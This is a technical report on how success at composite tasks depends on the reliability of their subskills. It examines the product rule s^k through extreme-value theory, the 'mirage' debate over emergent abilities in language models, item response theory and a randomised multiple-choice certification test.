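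If hurdle heights follow a logistic distribution, then at large heights each equal increase in height reduces the share of hurdles that are taller by about the same factor. The average gap between the highest and second-highest hurdles therefore stays close to $1/\alpha$ however many hurdles there are. If heights are normally distributed, that factor grows with height, so the tallest hurdles get closer together as their number grows, and a model that clears one of them is closer to clearing them all.

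In extreme-value theory, the highest of many independent draws has only three possible limiting shapes after rescaling. All the curves in the tables lead to the Gumbel shape. They differ in how much rescaling they need, which depends on the composite curve's width, so a composite can tend to a Gumbel curve whether or not it keeps getting narrower.

The reversed Weibull shape appears when hurdles have a maximum height, so a subskill becomes perfect at some finite amount of compute. If its failure rate falls linearly to zero in log-compute, $r$ grows in proportion to $k$ and the composite's width shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. The Fréchet shape appears when failures persist, for example if the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to log-compute. Then $r$ shrinks as subskills are added, and with ten times as many subskills, success takes ten times as much log-compute to rise from 10%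 to 90% (own arithmetic).

A failure rate that levels off above zero is worse still, because it caps success on the whole task. If no amount of compute gets any subskill past 99% success, a task that needs ten subskills can reach at most about 90%, and one that needs a hundred can reach at most about 37%.

### Answer length in the "mirage" argument

The best-known formula for the multi-step effect adds no steepness at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that sudden gains in language models come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric. Their toy model starts from the loss per token, a token being a chunk of text such as a digit or part of a word. They assume this loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, and they take the chance of getting one token right to be the exponential of minus the loss.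 An answer of $L$ tokens is correct only if every token is. In their notation the exponent is a negative number α. With $-b$ in its place, so that $b$ is positive, the accuracy is

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-b}\right)^{L} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c\,L^{1/b}}\right)^{-b}\right)$$

The two sides are equal because $L$ can move inside the bracket. Answer length therefore only replaces $c$ with $c\,L^{1/b}$, which shifts the curve to the right by $(\ln L)/b$ on the $\ln N$ axis. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* assumes the same Gumbel curve for its steps. For any length, including one token, the curve's maximum slope is $b/e$ and its 10–90 width is $3.08/b$ (own arithmetic).

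Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless say that longer sequences show "a sharp, unpredictable emergent ability" on a plot with a logarithmic size axis. Longer sequences look sharper because the plot leaves out smaller models, where single-token accuracy rises just as steeply. Suppose $b = 1$ and a model with 1 billion parameters gets a single token right 80% of the time. As models grow to 10 billion and then 100 billion parameters, single-token accuracy rises from 80% to 97.8% and then 99.8%, while accuracy on 20-token answers rises much more, from 1% to 64% and then 96%. Single-token accuracy rises by the same amount between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, but a plot that starts at 1 billion cuts off most of that rise (own arithmetic).

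This complicates the argument about metrics, because changing the metric removes the delay but not the steepness. The paper's alternative metric is token edit distance, which in the toy model is the expected number of wrong tokens. Per token, that is one minus single-token accuracy, so its curve is exactly as steep as the curve for exact-match accuracy. For either curve to go from 10% to 90% within a hundredfold range of model sizes, $b$ has to be at least 0.67 (own arithmetic). The product rule doesn't change $b$, so the steepness comes from the assumed loss curve.

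The part of the argument that still holds is that small test sets are likely to miss the low success rates of small models on long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the tasks.

They also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the product rule predicts. This supports the rule but can't identify the single-skill curve, because $s^L$ falls geometrically with $L$ whichever curve produced $s$. In a footnote, they concede that tokens don't really succeed independently, but defend the assumption as an approximation that reproduces the observed pattern.

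### Curves that survive being joined

Researchers who study educational tests came across the same property decades earlier. Their item response function gives the probability that an examinee answers a question correctly at each level of ability. Lord (1984), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Item Response Functions*, considered a question whose answer an examinee knows if and only if they know the answers to two other questions. He looked for a model in which all three response functions have the same mathematical form, and found the most general one with two parameters per question, to which a third can be added for guessing. He wanted such a model because these questions may turn up on real tests, and a response model should be able to handle them.

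Gumbel curves with a common rate α have this property, even if their locations differ. If two requirements have locations $m_1$ and $m_2$ on the log-compute axis, then

$$\exp\left(-e^{-\alpha(x-m_1)}\right)\exp\left(-e^{-\alpha(x-m_2)}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-\alpha(x-m)}\right)$$

$$m = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(e^{\alpha m_1} + e^{\alpha m_2}\right)$$

If α is 1 and one requirement is three units easier than the other, the product curve's location is only 0.05 above that of the harder requirement (own arithmetic). If the rates differ, the two exponentials don't combine into one, so the product is not a Gumbel curve. The product of logistic curves isn't logistic even when the rates are equal, because it lacks a logistic curve's symmetry.

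Lord also derived the corresponding model for a question that needs either of two pieces of knowledge. The failure rates then multiply, so the curve that keeps its form is the mirror image of the Gumbel curve, $1 - \exp(-e^{x})$. This is the curve in the tables whose failure rate falls exponentially with compute. If either of two equal subskills is enough, the failure rate changes from $e^{-C/c}$ to $e^{-2C/c}$, which only shifts the curve left. Requiring both subskills instead makes the curve steeper.

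The property matters for composite tasks because it's rarely clear what counts as one subskill. Carrying a digit could be one step or three (noticing the carry, remembering it and adding it). Suppose a researcher measures a single subskill that is in fact made up of ten logistic parts. Requiring ten such subskills narrows the success curve by only about 3%, as going from 10 to 100 subskills did in the previous section. If the researcher had assumed that the measured subskill was itself logistic, they would have predicted 27%.

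### The same curve on different axes

As a composite task requires more abilities, its success curve can become steeper on one axis and shallower on another. This happens in Okawa and colleagues' toy model of training, where the probability of having all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is $(1-(1-p)^t)^n$. The table shows the curve at $p = 1\%$, where one time constant, $1/p$, is about 100 steps (own arithmetic).

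| Abilities $n$ | Step at 10% | Step at 90% | Steps between | In time constants | Ratio of the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 219 | 2.20 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 296 | 2.98 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 376 | 682 | 306 | 3.07 | 1.8 |

As $n$ grows, the rise takes more training steps but gets much narrower on a logarithmic axis. This is because the start moves from step 10 to step 376, and 300 steps is a much smaller proportional change from step 376 than from step 10. The probability of lacking an ability falls exponentially with time, so this is the third curve in the earlier tables, with time in place of compute.

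The r/e rule works on either axis, provided that $r$ and the slope use the same one. Per training step, $r$ is constant at about $p$, and the maximum slope settles at $p/e$. Per unit of log-time, $r$ is $pt$, which is larger the later the rise takes place. Linear time suits a single training run at a steady pace, while log-time is closer to what a comparison shows when each model uses several times as much compute as the last.

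A researcher could also plot the composite's success rate against that of its subskills. With one subskill, raising the composite from 10% to 90% takes 80 percentage points of improvement. With ten, each subskill has to improve by 19.5 points, from 79.4% to 98.9%, and with a hundred, by only 2.2 points (own arithmetic). On this plot, the transition seems to sharpen without limit as subskills are added, even when the subskills are logistic. But a logistic curve flattens near 100%, so those 2.2 points span almost as much of the log-compute axis as the 19.5 points do.

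### When only a fraction of the subskills has to succeed

Many tests and jobs have a pass mark below 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a benchmark result can jump even though the underlying score changes smoothly with scale, because the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The jump is sharper when the score varies less from one attempt to the next. If the score is the share of $k$ independent subskills that succeed, this variation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the pass rate rises more steeply as $k$ grows.

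At a pass mark of 50%, the slope at the midpoint is close to $\sqrt{k/(8\pi)} \approx 0.2\sqrt{k}$ per logit. The table compares maximum slopes for several rules, all with logistic subskills (own arithmetic).

| Rule for success | 10 subskills | 100 subskills | 1,000 subskills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At most one fails | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| At least 90% succeed | 0.49 | 1.24 | 3.8 |
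| At least half succeed | 0.64 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

Allowing one failed subskill raises the ceiling on steepness but doesn't remove it. The ceiling disappears only if the number of allowed failures grows with the number of subskills. The delay then stops growing too, because the midpoint stays near the point where each subskill's success rate equals the pass mark. A task with a 90% pass mark reaches its midpoint when each subskill succeeds about 90% of the time, whether the task has a hundred subskills or a thousand.

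Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, model a job as $n$ skills, each with a decision-making subskill and an execution subskill. A worker, human or AI, performs each subskill at a level between 0 and 1 that varies randomly around an average, and the job succeeds if the combined error stays below a threshold. They prove that if the combined error is a plain average, success goes from unlikely to likely over a range of ability of order $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the random variation. In their example with 20 skills and $\sigma = 0.1$, raising the ability parameter for decisions from 0.492 to 0.513 increases the chance of success from 20% to 80%.

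The theorem assumes that different subskills vary independently, and it is useful only if no single subskill can change the combined error by much. An average meets the second condition because each of the $2n$ subskills moves it by at most $1/(2n)$. Ability in the theorem runs from 0 to 1 and is not linked to compute. This doesn't matter if the pass mark is in the middle of the range, where a smooth relation between ability and log-compute would preserve the $1/\sqrt{n}$ narrowing.

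The guarantee no longer holds if every subskill has to succeed. The combined error is then the largest of the individual errors, so one subskill can change it completely, and the theorem's bound no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Celis and colleagues treat this case separately, with two examples. When all the subskills are equally hard, the transition's width is of order $\sigma/n$, even narrower than for an average. (The paper gives the error threshold in this example as roughly 0.75, but the later steps require roughly 0.25.) But if one subskill is hard and the rest are trivial, success rises almost in a straight line over a wide range of ability.

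The transition is narrow because the random variation in this example has a hard limit. Slightly above the critical ability, a subskill's error can't exceed the threshold, so its failure rate reaches exactly zero and $r$ grows in proportion to $n$. A logistic subskill always has some chance of failing, so neither the theorem nor this example shows that the transition keeps getting sharper as subskills are added to a task that requires all of its logistic subskills.

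Even with a pass mark, the steepness of the success curve depends on how independent the subskills are. Celis and colleagues tested this on a model of a computer programmer's job with 18 skills, using occupational data from the US Department of Labor. With independent subskills, the ability parameter had to rise by 0.27 to take success from 20% to 80%. When each subskill had a 40% chance of depending on a shared condition, such as the worker's fatigue that day, the required rise was 0.44.

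## When the product of equal, independent curves is a fair approximation

The formula $s^k$ needs only one subskill's success rate and the number of subskills. It ignores differences between the subskills and any connection between their failures. Some of these omissions change a forecast only slightly, but others make it useless.

### Unequal difficulty

Suppose the subskills all improve at the same rate α but reach 50% at different levels of compute. Let $x$ be log-compute measured in logits, and let $b_i$ be the midpoint of subskill $i$ on that scale. Its success rate is $1/(1+e^{b_i-x})$, and once the subskill is reliable, $-\ln s_i$ is close to $e^{b_i-x}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so near the top

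$$-\ln P \approx \sum_i e^{b_i-x} = k_{\text{eff}}\,e^{b_{\max}-x}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i e^{b_i-b_{\max}}$$

Here $b_{\max}$ is the midpoint of the hardest subskill. The effective number of subskills, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of subskills, all as hard as the hardest one, that would give the same failure rate as the real mixture. The hardest subskill counts as 1, a subskill one logit easier counts as 0.37, and one three logits easier counts as 0.05. The table compares three tasks that each need ten subskills (own arithmetic).

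| Ten subskills | Effective number | Delay past the hardest subskill, in logits | 10–90 width, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 10 | 2.63 | 3.20 |
| Midpoints one logit apart | 1.58 | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| Nine easy, one six logits harder | 1.02 | 0.04 | 4.23 |

A single subskill has a width of 4.39 logits, so the task in the last row behaves almost exactly like its hardest subskill alone.

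The effective number of subskills is exact only as success approaches 100%. At lower success rates, the easier subskills also fail often enough to matter, so the task counts as more subskills. The task with midpoints one logit apart counts as 1.68 subskills at 50% success and 1.89 at 10%.

For that same task, the formula $s^k$ is badly wrong whichever subskill's success rate is used for $s$. At α = 1, raising the hardest subskill's success rate to the tenth power overestimates the compute needed for 50% success by a factor of about seven, while using a subskill of average difficulty underestimates it by a factor of about thirteen (own arithmetic).

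Moderate scatter in the midpoints of many subskills is easier to correct for. If the midpoints follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ logits, the composite's midpoint lies about $\ln k + 0.37 + \sigma^2/2$ above the average subskill's. A standard deviation of one logit raises the composite's midpoint by another half a logit, which requires 1.6 times the compute at α = 1. With much larger scatter, a few very hard subskills dominate the sum and this correction becomes unreliable (own arithmetic).

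*Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions* (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) describes a model from psychological testing, by Susan Embretson, that multiplies logistic curves but gives each component its own difficulty. The paper also reanalyses data from a test in which 417 schoolchildren saw how neighbouring objects in a series compared, then had to deduce how two that were not neighbours compared. A task counted as correct only if the child answered all its questions by deduction.

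The task's difficulty (the ability at which a child has an even chance of success) was −0.38 logits with three sticks, 1.88 with four and 6.06 with five. If each premise and each question counts as a subskill, the tasks have three, five and seven subskills. Equal, independent subskills would have raised the difficulty by 0.56 logits and then 0.36, but the measured increases were 2.26 and 4.18 (own arithmetic). Either the added subskills were much harder than the others, or remembering more premises made all the subskills harder.

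A model with an ordinary logistic curve for every task still fitted these data well, so a good logistic fit to a composite task is weak evidence about how many subskills the task has or how they combine.

The imbalance also appears in some language-model tasks. *CDR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out data-cleaning recipes made up of several operations. In one group of recipes, the model had to detect a false statement, mark where it was, classify it and correct it. Most of the difficulty lay in the finer-grained operations, and combining them all added only a small further penalty, as expected with an effective number near 1.

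### One missing component

People who expect AI progress to come in jumps often picture a capable machine that lacks one part. Ethan Mollick's essay *The Shape of AI* gives a recent version, in which a system is only as functional as its worst component and lurches forward when developers fix it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A valuable task needs many subskills and fails if any one of them fails.
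2. AI systems become good at most of these subskills long before the last.
3. Success on the task therefore stays near zero while most of its parts work.
4. When the last subskill arrives, success on the task jumps.

The first premise is true of composite tasks by definition, but many valuable tasks aren't strictly composite. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and support, reproduced twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would traditionally take about twelve work-years. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors in the reviews, but they meant a person still had to be involved. The system had therefore mostly succeeded if the goal was to save labour, but not if it was to finish a review without human help.

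The second premise has better support. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable models available as performing at expert level on many hard tasks while failing others that most people find simple.

The third follows from the product rule. In the task with nine easy subskills and one that is six logits harder, when the easy ones each succeed 95% of the time, the hard one succeeds 4.7% of the time and the whole task 3%. The average success rate over the ten subskills is 86%, and raising that average to the tenth power would predict 23% (own arithmetic). Such a prediction is too high whenever the subskills' success rates differ, because for a given average, a product is largest when its factors are equal.

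The fourth step does not follow. As in the missing-gear case, once the other subskills have stopped changing, the task's success rate rises no faster than the last subskill's. In the task with one subskill six logits harder than the nine easy ones, those nine are still improving slightly, so the task's maximum slope is 2% higher than a single subskill's. Going from 10% to 90% success still takes a 69-fold increase in compute at α = 1, compared with 81-fold for a single subskill (own arithmetic). The $4/e$ limit would hold even if the other subskills were improving quickly.

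The last subskill may improve abruptly, even without a new method, if developers give a system access to something it lacked, such as an email account. How much the task gains then depends on how reliable the other subskills are. If a tenth subskill goes from 0% to 100% while the other nine stand at 70%, success on the task rises from 0% to 4%. If the other nine stand at 99%, it rises to 91% (own arithmetic).

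Mollick's main example is a tool that turns documents into slides. Language models could already summarise the documents, but they had to write code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. The tool improved at once when Google's new image model, Nano Banana Pro, could draw whole slides well enough to use. Mollick also shows how badly an image model handled one of his test prompts in 2021. Image models had been improving for years, so the tool's sudden improvement may be due as much to the gap between product releases and the quality users need as to any sudden gain in drawing ability.

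AI Impacts offers an economic reason to doubt sudden gains in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the guns would cost so much more that buyers would see no jump in value for money. AI Impacts did not know how well the evidence supported this reasoning.

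Issa Rice's wiki raises the question of whether this argument assumes people can locate the threshold in advance. This matters because developers can't concentrate on a missing subskill until they know which one it is. Once they know, their effort could make that subskill improve faster with compute than the others did. Mollick thinks this happened with mathematics after it became an obvious obstacle. A forecaster who expects a jump therefore needs evidence about how the last subskill in particular will improve.

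### Different rates, ceilings and guesses

Subskills may also improve at different rates. Mollick cites an attempt to map AI abilities that found rapid gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning but very little in memory. Assuming equal rates causes little error in a forecast of the midpoint but a large error near 100%. At high compute $C$, each subskill's failure rate falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha_i}$, so the subskill with the smallest $\alpha_i$ eventually accounts for almost all the failures.

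Suppose ten subskills all reach 50% at the same compute, which serves as the unit in this table (own arithmetic).

| Success on the task | All ten at α = 1 | Nine at α = 1, one at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 18 |
| 90% | 94 | 222 |
| 99% | 994 | 11,500 |

The slow subskill adds 30% to the compute needed for 50% success but multiplies the compute needed for 99% success by nearly twelve. Someone who assumed the same rate for every subskill and fitted it to the first half of the rise would badly underestimate the compute needed for 99% success.

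If each step has a 1% failure rate that no amount of compute removes, the task's success rate can reach at most 50.5% with 68 steps and stays below 50% with 69 or more. With 32 steps, the length of a network test covered later, the maximum is 72%.

The ceiling also delays success on shorter tasks. At α = 1, it multiplies the compute needed for 50% success by 3.7 for a 50-step task and by about 70 for a 68-step task (own arithmetic). A difference of one percentage point in a subskill's best possible score is easy to miss on a test, but missing it here would make the forecast useless.

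Guessing gives the success curve a floor, a minimum success rate even for people who have none of the subskills. Junker and Sijtsma compare a model in which people slip or guess at each step with one in which they slip or guess once for the whole task. In the first model, a guess rate of $g$ per step gives a task with $k$ steps a floor of $g^k$. With a 25% chance of guessing right and ten steps, the floor is about one in a million in the first model and 25% in the second. A multiple-choice question that asks only for the final answer is closer to the second model.

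Guessing at each step barely raises the floor of a long task's success curve, but it shortens the delay. If a model that can't do a step still gets it right half the time, guessing removes half of that step's failures at every level of compute. With ten such steps, the composite's midpoint comes 0.77 logits earlier (own arithmetic).

### Failures that come together

Even if failures aren't independent, the separate success rates still limit how often the whole task can succeed:

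$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-s_i)\Big) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i s_i$$

If ten subskills each succeed 95% of the time, the task's success rate can range from 50%, if no two subskills ever fail on the same attempt, to 95%, if they always fail together. The product of the ten rates is about 60%, close to the bottom of that range (own arithmetic).

Even a rare shared cause of failure can make the product noticeably inaccurate. Suppose a model attempts a ten-step task and misreads the instructions in 2% of attempts, which makes every step fail. Otherwise the steps fail independently, and each step succeeds in 95% of all attempts. The task then succeeds 72% of the time, whereas multiplying the ten step success rates gives 60% (own arithmetic).

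The same limits apply to the delay. For ten equally hard subskills, the delay is zero if failures always coincide and 2.94 logits if they never do. The product rule gives 2.63 logits, so at α = 1 a task whose subskill failures never coincide needs 36% more compute than the rule predicts. This excess approaches 39% as the number of subskills grows. The product rule's delay is therefore close to the largest possible, provided each subskill succeeds as often within the task as it does alone.

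The $4/e$ limit on steepness, however, depends on independence. If failures never coincided, the 10–90 width for ten subskills would shrink from 3.20 logits to 2.28 (own arithmetic). It is hard to think of a mechanism that would keep failures apart, whereas misread instructions and confusing questions can easily cause several at once. Failures that coincide make the composite's curve more like a single subskill's.

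Test designers usually assume that, for a person of a given ability, success on one question does not change the probability of success on the next. In *Conjunctive Item Response Theory Kernels*, Jannarone (1986) questioned this assumption for abilities that need several components at once, such as reasoning by verbal analogy, which needs both vocabulary and inductive reasoning. He contrasted these with compensatory abilities, in which strength in one component makes up for weakness in another and adding scores makes more sense than multiplying them.

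Jannarone built models in which getting two particular questions both right gives more information about ability than the two results do separately. In these models, success on one question generally depends on success on another, even among people of equal ability. That dependence comes from how he built the models. Embretson's product of logistic curves avoids it, so needing every component doesn't by itself make failures dependent. Jannarone also reported that earlier attempts to add products of question scores had failed to improve predictions on fresh data. He blamed their statistical methods, but it may be hard to tell the two kinds of ability apart from test scores.

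### Subskills that change in combination

All of these limits assume that a subskill works as well inside the composite task as it does alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an exception. It tested pairs of skills, some for handling digits and others for editing records. When a language model had to apply both skills in a single request, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%. When the work was split across two requests, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

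Dependence between the steps can't explain a gap that large. If two steps each succeed at least 88% of the time, both succeed in at least 76% of attempts, however their failures overlap (own arithmetic). The success rates themselves must have fallen sharply when the model had to apply both skills at once.

The same skills usually combined well with operations that appeared in the model's training, with a median accuracy of 100% in one call. But familiarity wasn't the only thing that differed in this comparison, so it can't establish that familiarity was the reason. In another test, accuracy was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other. The product rule can't represent this difference, because multiplication gives the same answer in either order.

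Other evidence for interaction is weaker than it first appears. *STaD* (2026) tested which skills held models back by helping them with selected parts of a problem. On one set of arithmetic problems, a model with about 7 billion parameters succeeded 22% of the time with help on one skill and 44% with help on two. *STaD* concludes that failures often come from interactions between skills.

But independent skills could produce the same doubling, if the second skill succeeded half the time without help. A sharper test needs four success rates: with no help, with help on each skill alone, and with help on both. If the skills are independent and help makes them perfect, then

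$$P_{\text{none}} \times P_{\text{both}} = P_{\text{first}} \times P_{\text{second}}$$

A clear departure from this equality would suggest an interaction, or help that leaves a skill imperfect (own arithmetic).

*CDR-Bench* has a similar ambiguity. When models had to score a text on several criteria and get every score exactly right, those that were better at single criteria collapsed more. If collapse means the gap in percentage points, the product rule predicts this for weak and middling models. With ten subskills, the gap between $s$ and $s^{10}$ grows until $s$ reaches 77%, where it is 70 points, and then shrinks (own arithmetic).

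### What averages conceal

Researchers often have only success rates averaged over several models or many people. Even if failures are independent for each model or person, the average of $s^k$ is at least as large as the average of $s$ raised to the power $k$. The two are equal only when all of them have the same $s$ or when $k$ is 1.

Suppose several training runs use the same compute, and half produce models that succeed at each step 99% of the time while the others succeed 71% of the time. The better models complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and the worse ones 3%, for an average of 47%. The average per-step success rate of 85% would predict only 20%. In the pooled data, two given steps both fail in 4.2% of attempts, almost twice the 2.25% that independence would predict from the averages (own arithmetic). A researcher might conclude that one failure causes another, but the failures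 are correlated because the weaker models fail more often at every step.

Averaging over ability also flattens the success curve. If individuals at the same compute differ in ability by a standard deviation of one logit, and each one's subskills move up or down together, the spread of the average curve grows from 1.32 to 1.66 logits for ten subskills and from 1.81 to 2.07 for one. The ratio of the composite's spread to the single subskill's therefore rises from 73% to 80%. With a standard deviation of three logits, the ratio is 94%, and most of the composite's extra steepness is gone (own arithmetic). Averaging over tasks of different difficulty flattens curves in the same way.

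### What to measure before using $s^k$

- Each subskill's success rate inside the composite task, with correct inputs from the earlier steps. Success in isolation isn't enough.
- The difficulty of each subskill and its rate of improvement over several levels of compute. If one is much harder or slower than the rest, its own curve is a better forecast than $s^k$.
- Failure rates near 100% success. At 95% confidence, it takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1% (own arithmetic).
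- How often subskills fail together within a single model, compared with the product of their failure rates.
- The chance of guessing correctly, both at each step and for the task as a whole.
- Whether the system can retry a step or take another route to the answer, since either breaks the product rule, as when children in the test that Junker and Sijtsma reanalysed apparently compared disks by eye instead of deducing which was larger.

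## A randomised test with human examinees

Long tasks usually differ from short ones in ways other than length, as they seem to have for the schoolchildren who compared sticks. A certification test for information technology workers avoided much of this problem by randomly varying how many judgements an examinee had to get right on the same question.

### Ability in place of compute

The item response functions that Lord studied belong to item response theory, the statistics behind many such tests. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the function is a logistic curve in the examinee's ability, and an examinee whose ability equals the difficulty of a question (an "item") has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration and analysis of a generalized one-parameter item response model*. A common extension, the two-parameter model, also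 gives each item its own slope. Ability corresponds to log-compute, difficulty to the midpoint, and slope to the rate α. Nobody can observe ability directly, so psychometricians estimate it from the answers, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Both of these curves are symmetric. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, questioned that tradition and proposed a family of curves that can be lopsided:

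$$P = \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}\right]^{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is ability, $a$ and $b$ are the slope and difficulty of a single step, and ξ (xi) is the exponent. This is the formula $s^k$ with ξ in place of $k$, except that ξ can be any positive number.

When ξ is a whole number, the model exactly describes a task in which ξ equal steps must all succeed. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, show this by multiplying out the denominator, which gives one term for each possible number of failed steps. When ξ is 4, there is one way to succeed at every step, four ways to fail one step, six to fail two, four to fail three and one to fail all four.

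If the exponent counts steps, the lopsidedness of an item's curve should show how complex the item is. Lee and Bolt (2017) explored this idea with simulations and real test data in *Asymmetric Item Characteristic Curves and Item Complexity*. In the simulations, when an item required every step to succeed, having more steps made its curve more lopsided. On most real tests, though, nobody knows how many steps an item has, so the estimate can't be checked against the true number.

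### Options shown one at a time

Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, studied a test where the number of required subskills was known. Employers used the test in hiring decisions. The 648 examinees, mostly college-educated and mostly in Asian countries, took it in 2016 and 2017. It had two versions of 59 items each, with 35 items in common, for a total of 83 different items.

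The computer showed an item's options one at a time in random order, and the examinee judged each one correct or incorrect. A wrong judgement ended the item with a score of zero. Otherwise, the item ended once the examinee had accepted every correct option. Sometimes the computer then showed one more option, so that examinees couldn't tell they had finished.

Suppose an item has four options, one of which is correct. If the correct option happens to come first, the examinee needs one right judgement. If it comes last, the examinee needs four, rejecting three wrong options and then accepting the right one. Bolt and colleagues call this number the scheduled number of options, because an examinee who makes a mistake never sees the remaining options. Their practical concern was fairness, because examinees whose correct options happen to come late on many items face a harder test.

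Of the 83 items, 54 had one correct option, 24 had two and 5 had three. The table gives the averages that Bolt and colleagues report. The last column, calculated for this report, is ξ divided by the number of judgements.

| Correct options | Judgements required | Share correct | Item-total correlation | Mean ξ | ξ per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 49% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
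| 1 | 3 | 37% | 0.38 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 0.40 | 1.82 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 47% | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3 | 32% | 0.31 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 22% | 0.34 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 34% | 0.35 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4 | 26% | 0.38 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5 | 19% | 0.35 | 2.53 | 0.51 |

### Later and steeper

Success falls with every added judgement, as the product rule implies. The item-total correlation measures how closely success on an item tracks the examinee's total score, so it's a rough guide to steepness. Among items with one correct option, it rises from 0.22 for those needing one judgement to 0.40 for those needing four. The correlation drops only once in the table, from four judgements to five, and that drop is based on only five items.

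With the average exponents for items with one correct option, the formulas for identical subskills give a midpoint shift of 1.49 logits and a 38% rise in maximum slope from one judgement to four. Exponents of exactly 1 and 4 would have given 1.66 logits and 31% (own arithmetic).

The delay varies a lot between items. On one item with a single correct option, the ability needed for a 50% chance of success rises by 2.5 standard deviations when the number of required judgements goes from one to four. On another with three correct options, going from three judgements to five raises it by only 0.6 (own arithmetic from the published estimates). Bolt and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on some items are more tempting.

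Guessing probably accounts for some of the extra steepness. An examinee who flipped a coin for every option would pass half the items that needed one judgement and one in sixteen of those that needed four. If everyone had at least a 50% chance on each judgement, the maximum slope would about double between one judgement and four (own arithmetic). Part of the rise in the item-total correlation may therefore occur because guessing helps less on the longer versions.

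### Why multiplying the first figure goes wrong

On items with one correct option, 64% of attempts succeed when only one judgement is needed. Multiplying that rate by itself for each additional judgement predicts success rates of 41% for two judgements, 26% for three and 17% for four. The actual rates are 49%, 37% and 31%, so the prediction for four judgements is too low by almost half.

One cause is that the figures average over examinees of different ability and items of different difficulty, which makes simple multiplication give too low a result, as the previous section showed. If this were the whole explanation and all judgements on an item were equally hard, the success rate per judgement would need a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across examinees and items to raise 41% to 49%. If those rates followed a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1),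 the expected shares for three and four judgements would be 40% and 35%, which is somewhat too high.

The judgements may also differ in difficulty. When only one is required, examinees always have to accept the correct option, and each further judgement requires them to reject a wrong one. If everyone has a 64% chance of accepting the correct option and a 77% chance of rejecting a wrong one, the expected shares for two, three and four judgements are 49%, 38% and 29% (own arithmetic). These are closer to the real figures, though people do vary.

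The fitted exponents allow a rough comparison of the two causes because they take ability into account. In the raw averages, four judgements are as hard as 2.6 acceptances of the correct option, since $0.64^{2.6}$ is about 0.31. With the average fitted exponents, the figure is 1.82 divided by 0.62, or 2.9. Most of the gap to four therefore remains after allowing for ability, which suggests that the judgements are unequal (own arithmetic).

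On items with two correct options, the simple formula fits. A success rate of 68.5% per judgement gives 47%, 32% and 22% for two, three and four judgements, matching the reported shares. The fit is partly luck, because variation in ability should have raised success on the longer versions above the formula's predictions, and harder wrong options on these items probably lowered it again. Each wrong option adds 0.62 to the exponent here, compared with about 0.51 for each correct one (own arithmetic).

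### How well the power model fits

Bolt and colleagues compared five models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), where lower is better. The DIC adds the mean deviance, a measure of misfit, to an estimate of how many parameters the model effectively uses.

| Model | Mean deviance | Effective parameters | DIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ignoring the number of judgements | 43,875 | 732 | 44,607 |
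| Logistic, separate difficulty for each number | 40,939 | 954 | 41,893 |
| Logistic, separate difficulty and slope | 40,682 | 1,108 | 41,790 |
| Power model, separate ξ | 40,799 | 679 | 41,478 |
| Power model, ξ proportional to the number | 40,868 | 682 | 41,550 |

The number of judgements clearly matters, since ignoring it raises the DIC by about 3,000 points. The power model with a separate ξ for each number has the lowest DIC, 312 points below the logistic model with separate difficulties and slopes. It leads only because it has 429 fewer effective parameters, since the logistic model's mean deviance is 117 lower.

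DIC's penalty for complexity needs to be interpreted with care here. The best-scoring power model has 469 item parameters and the plainest logistic model has 166, yet DIC treats the power model as the simpler of the two. If the penalty were based on the number of parameters, the logistic model with separate difficulties and slopes could well have won (own arithmetic). The comparison is respectable evidence that the power model is a compact description, but weaker evidence that the curves have its lopsided shape.

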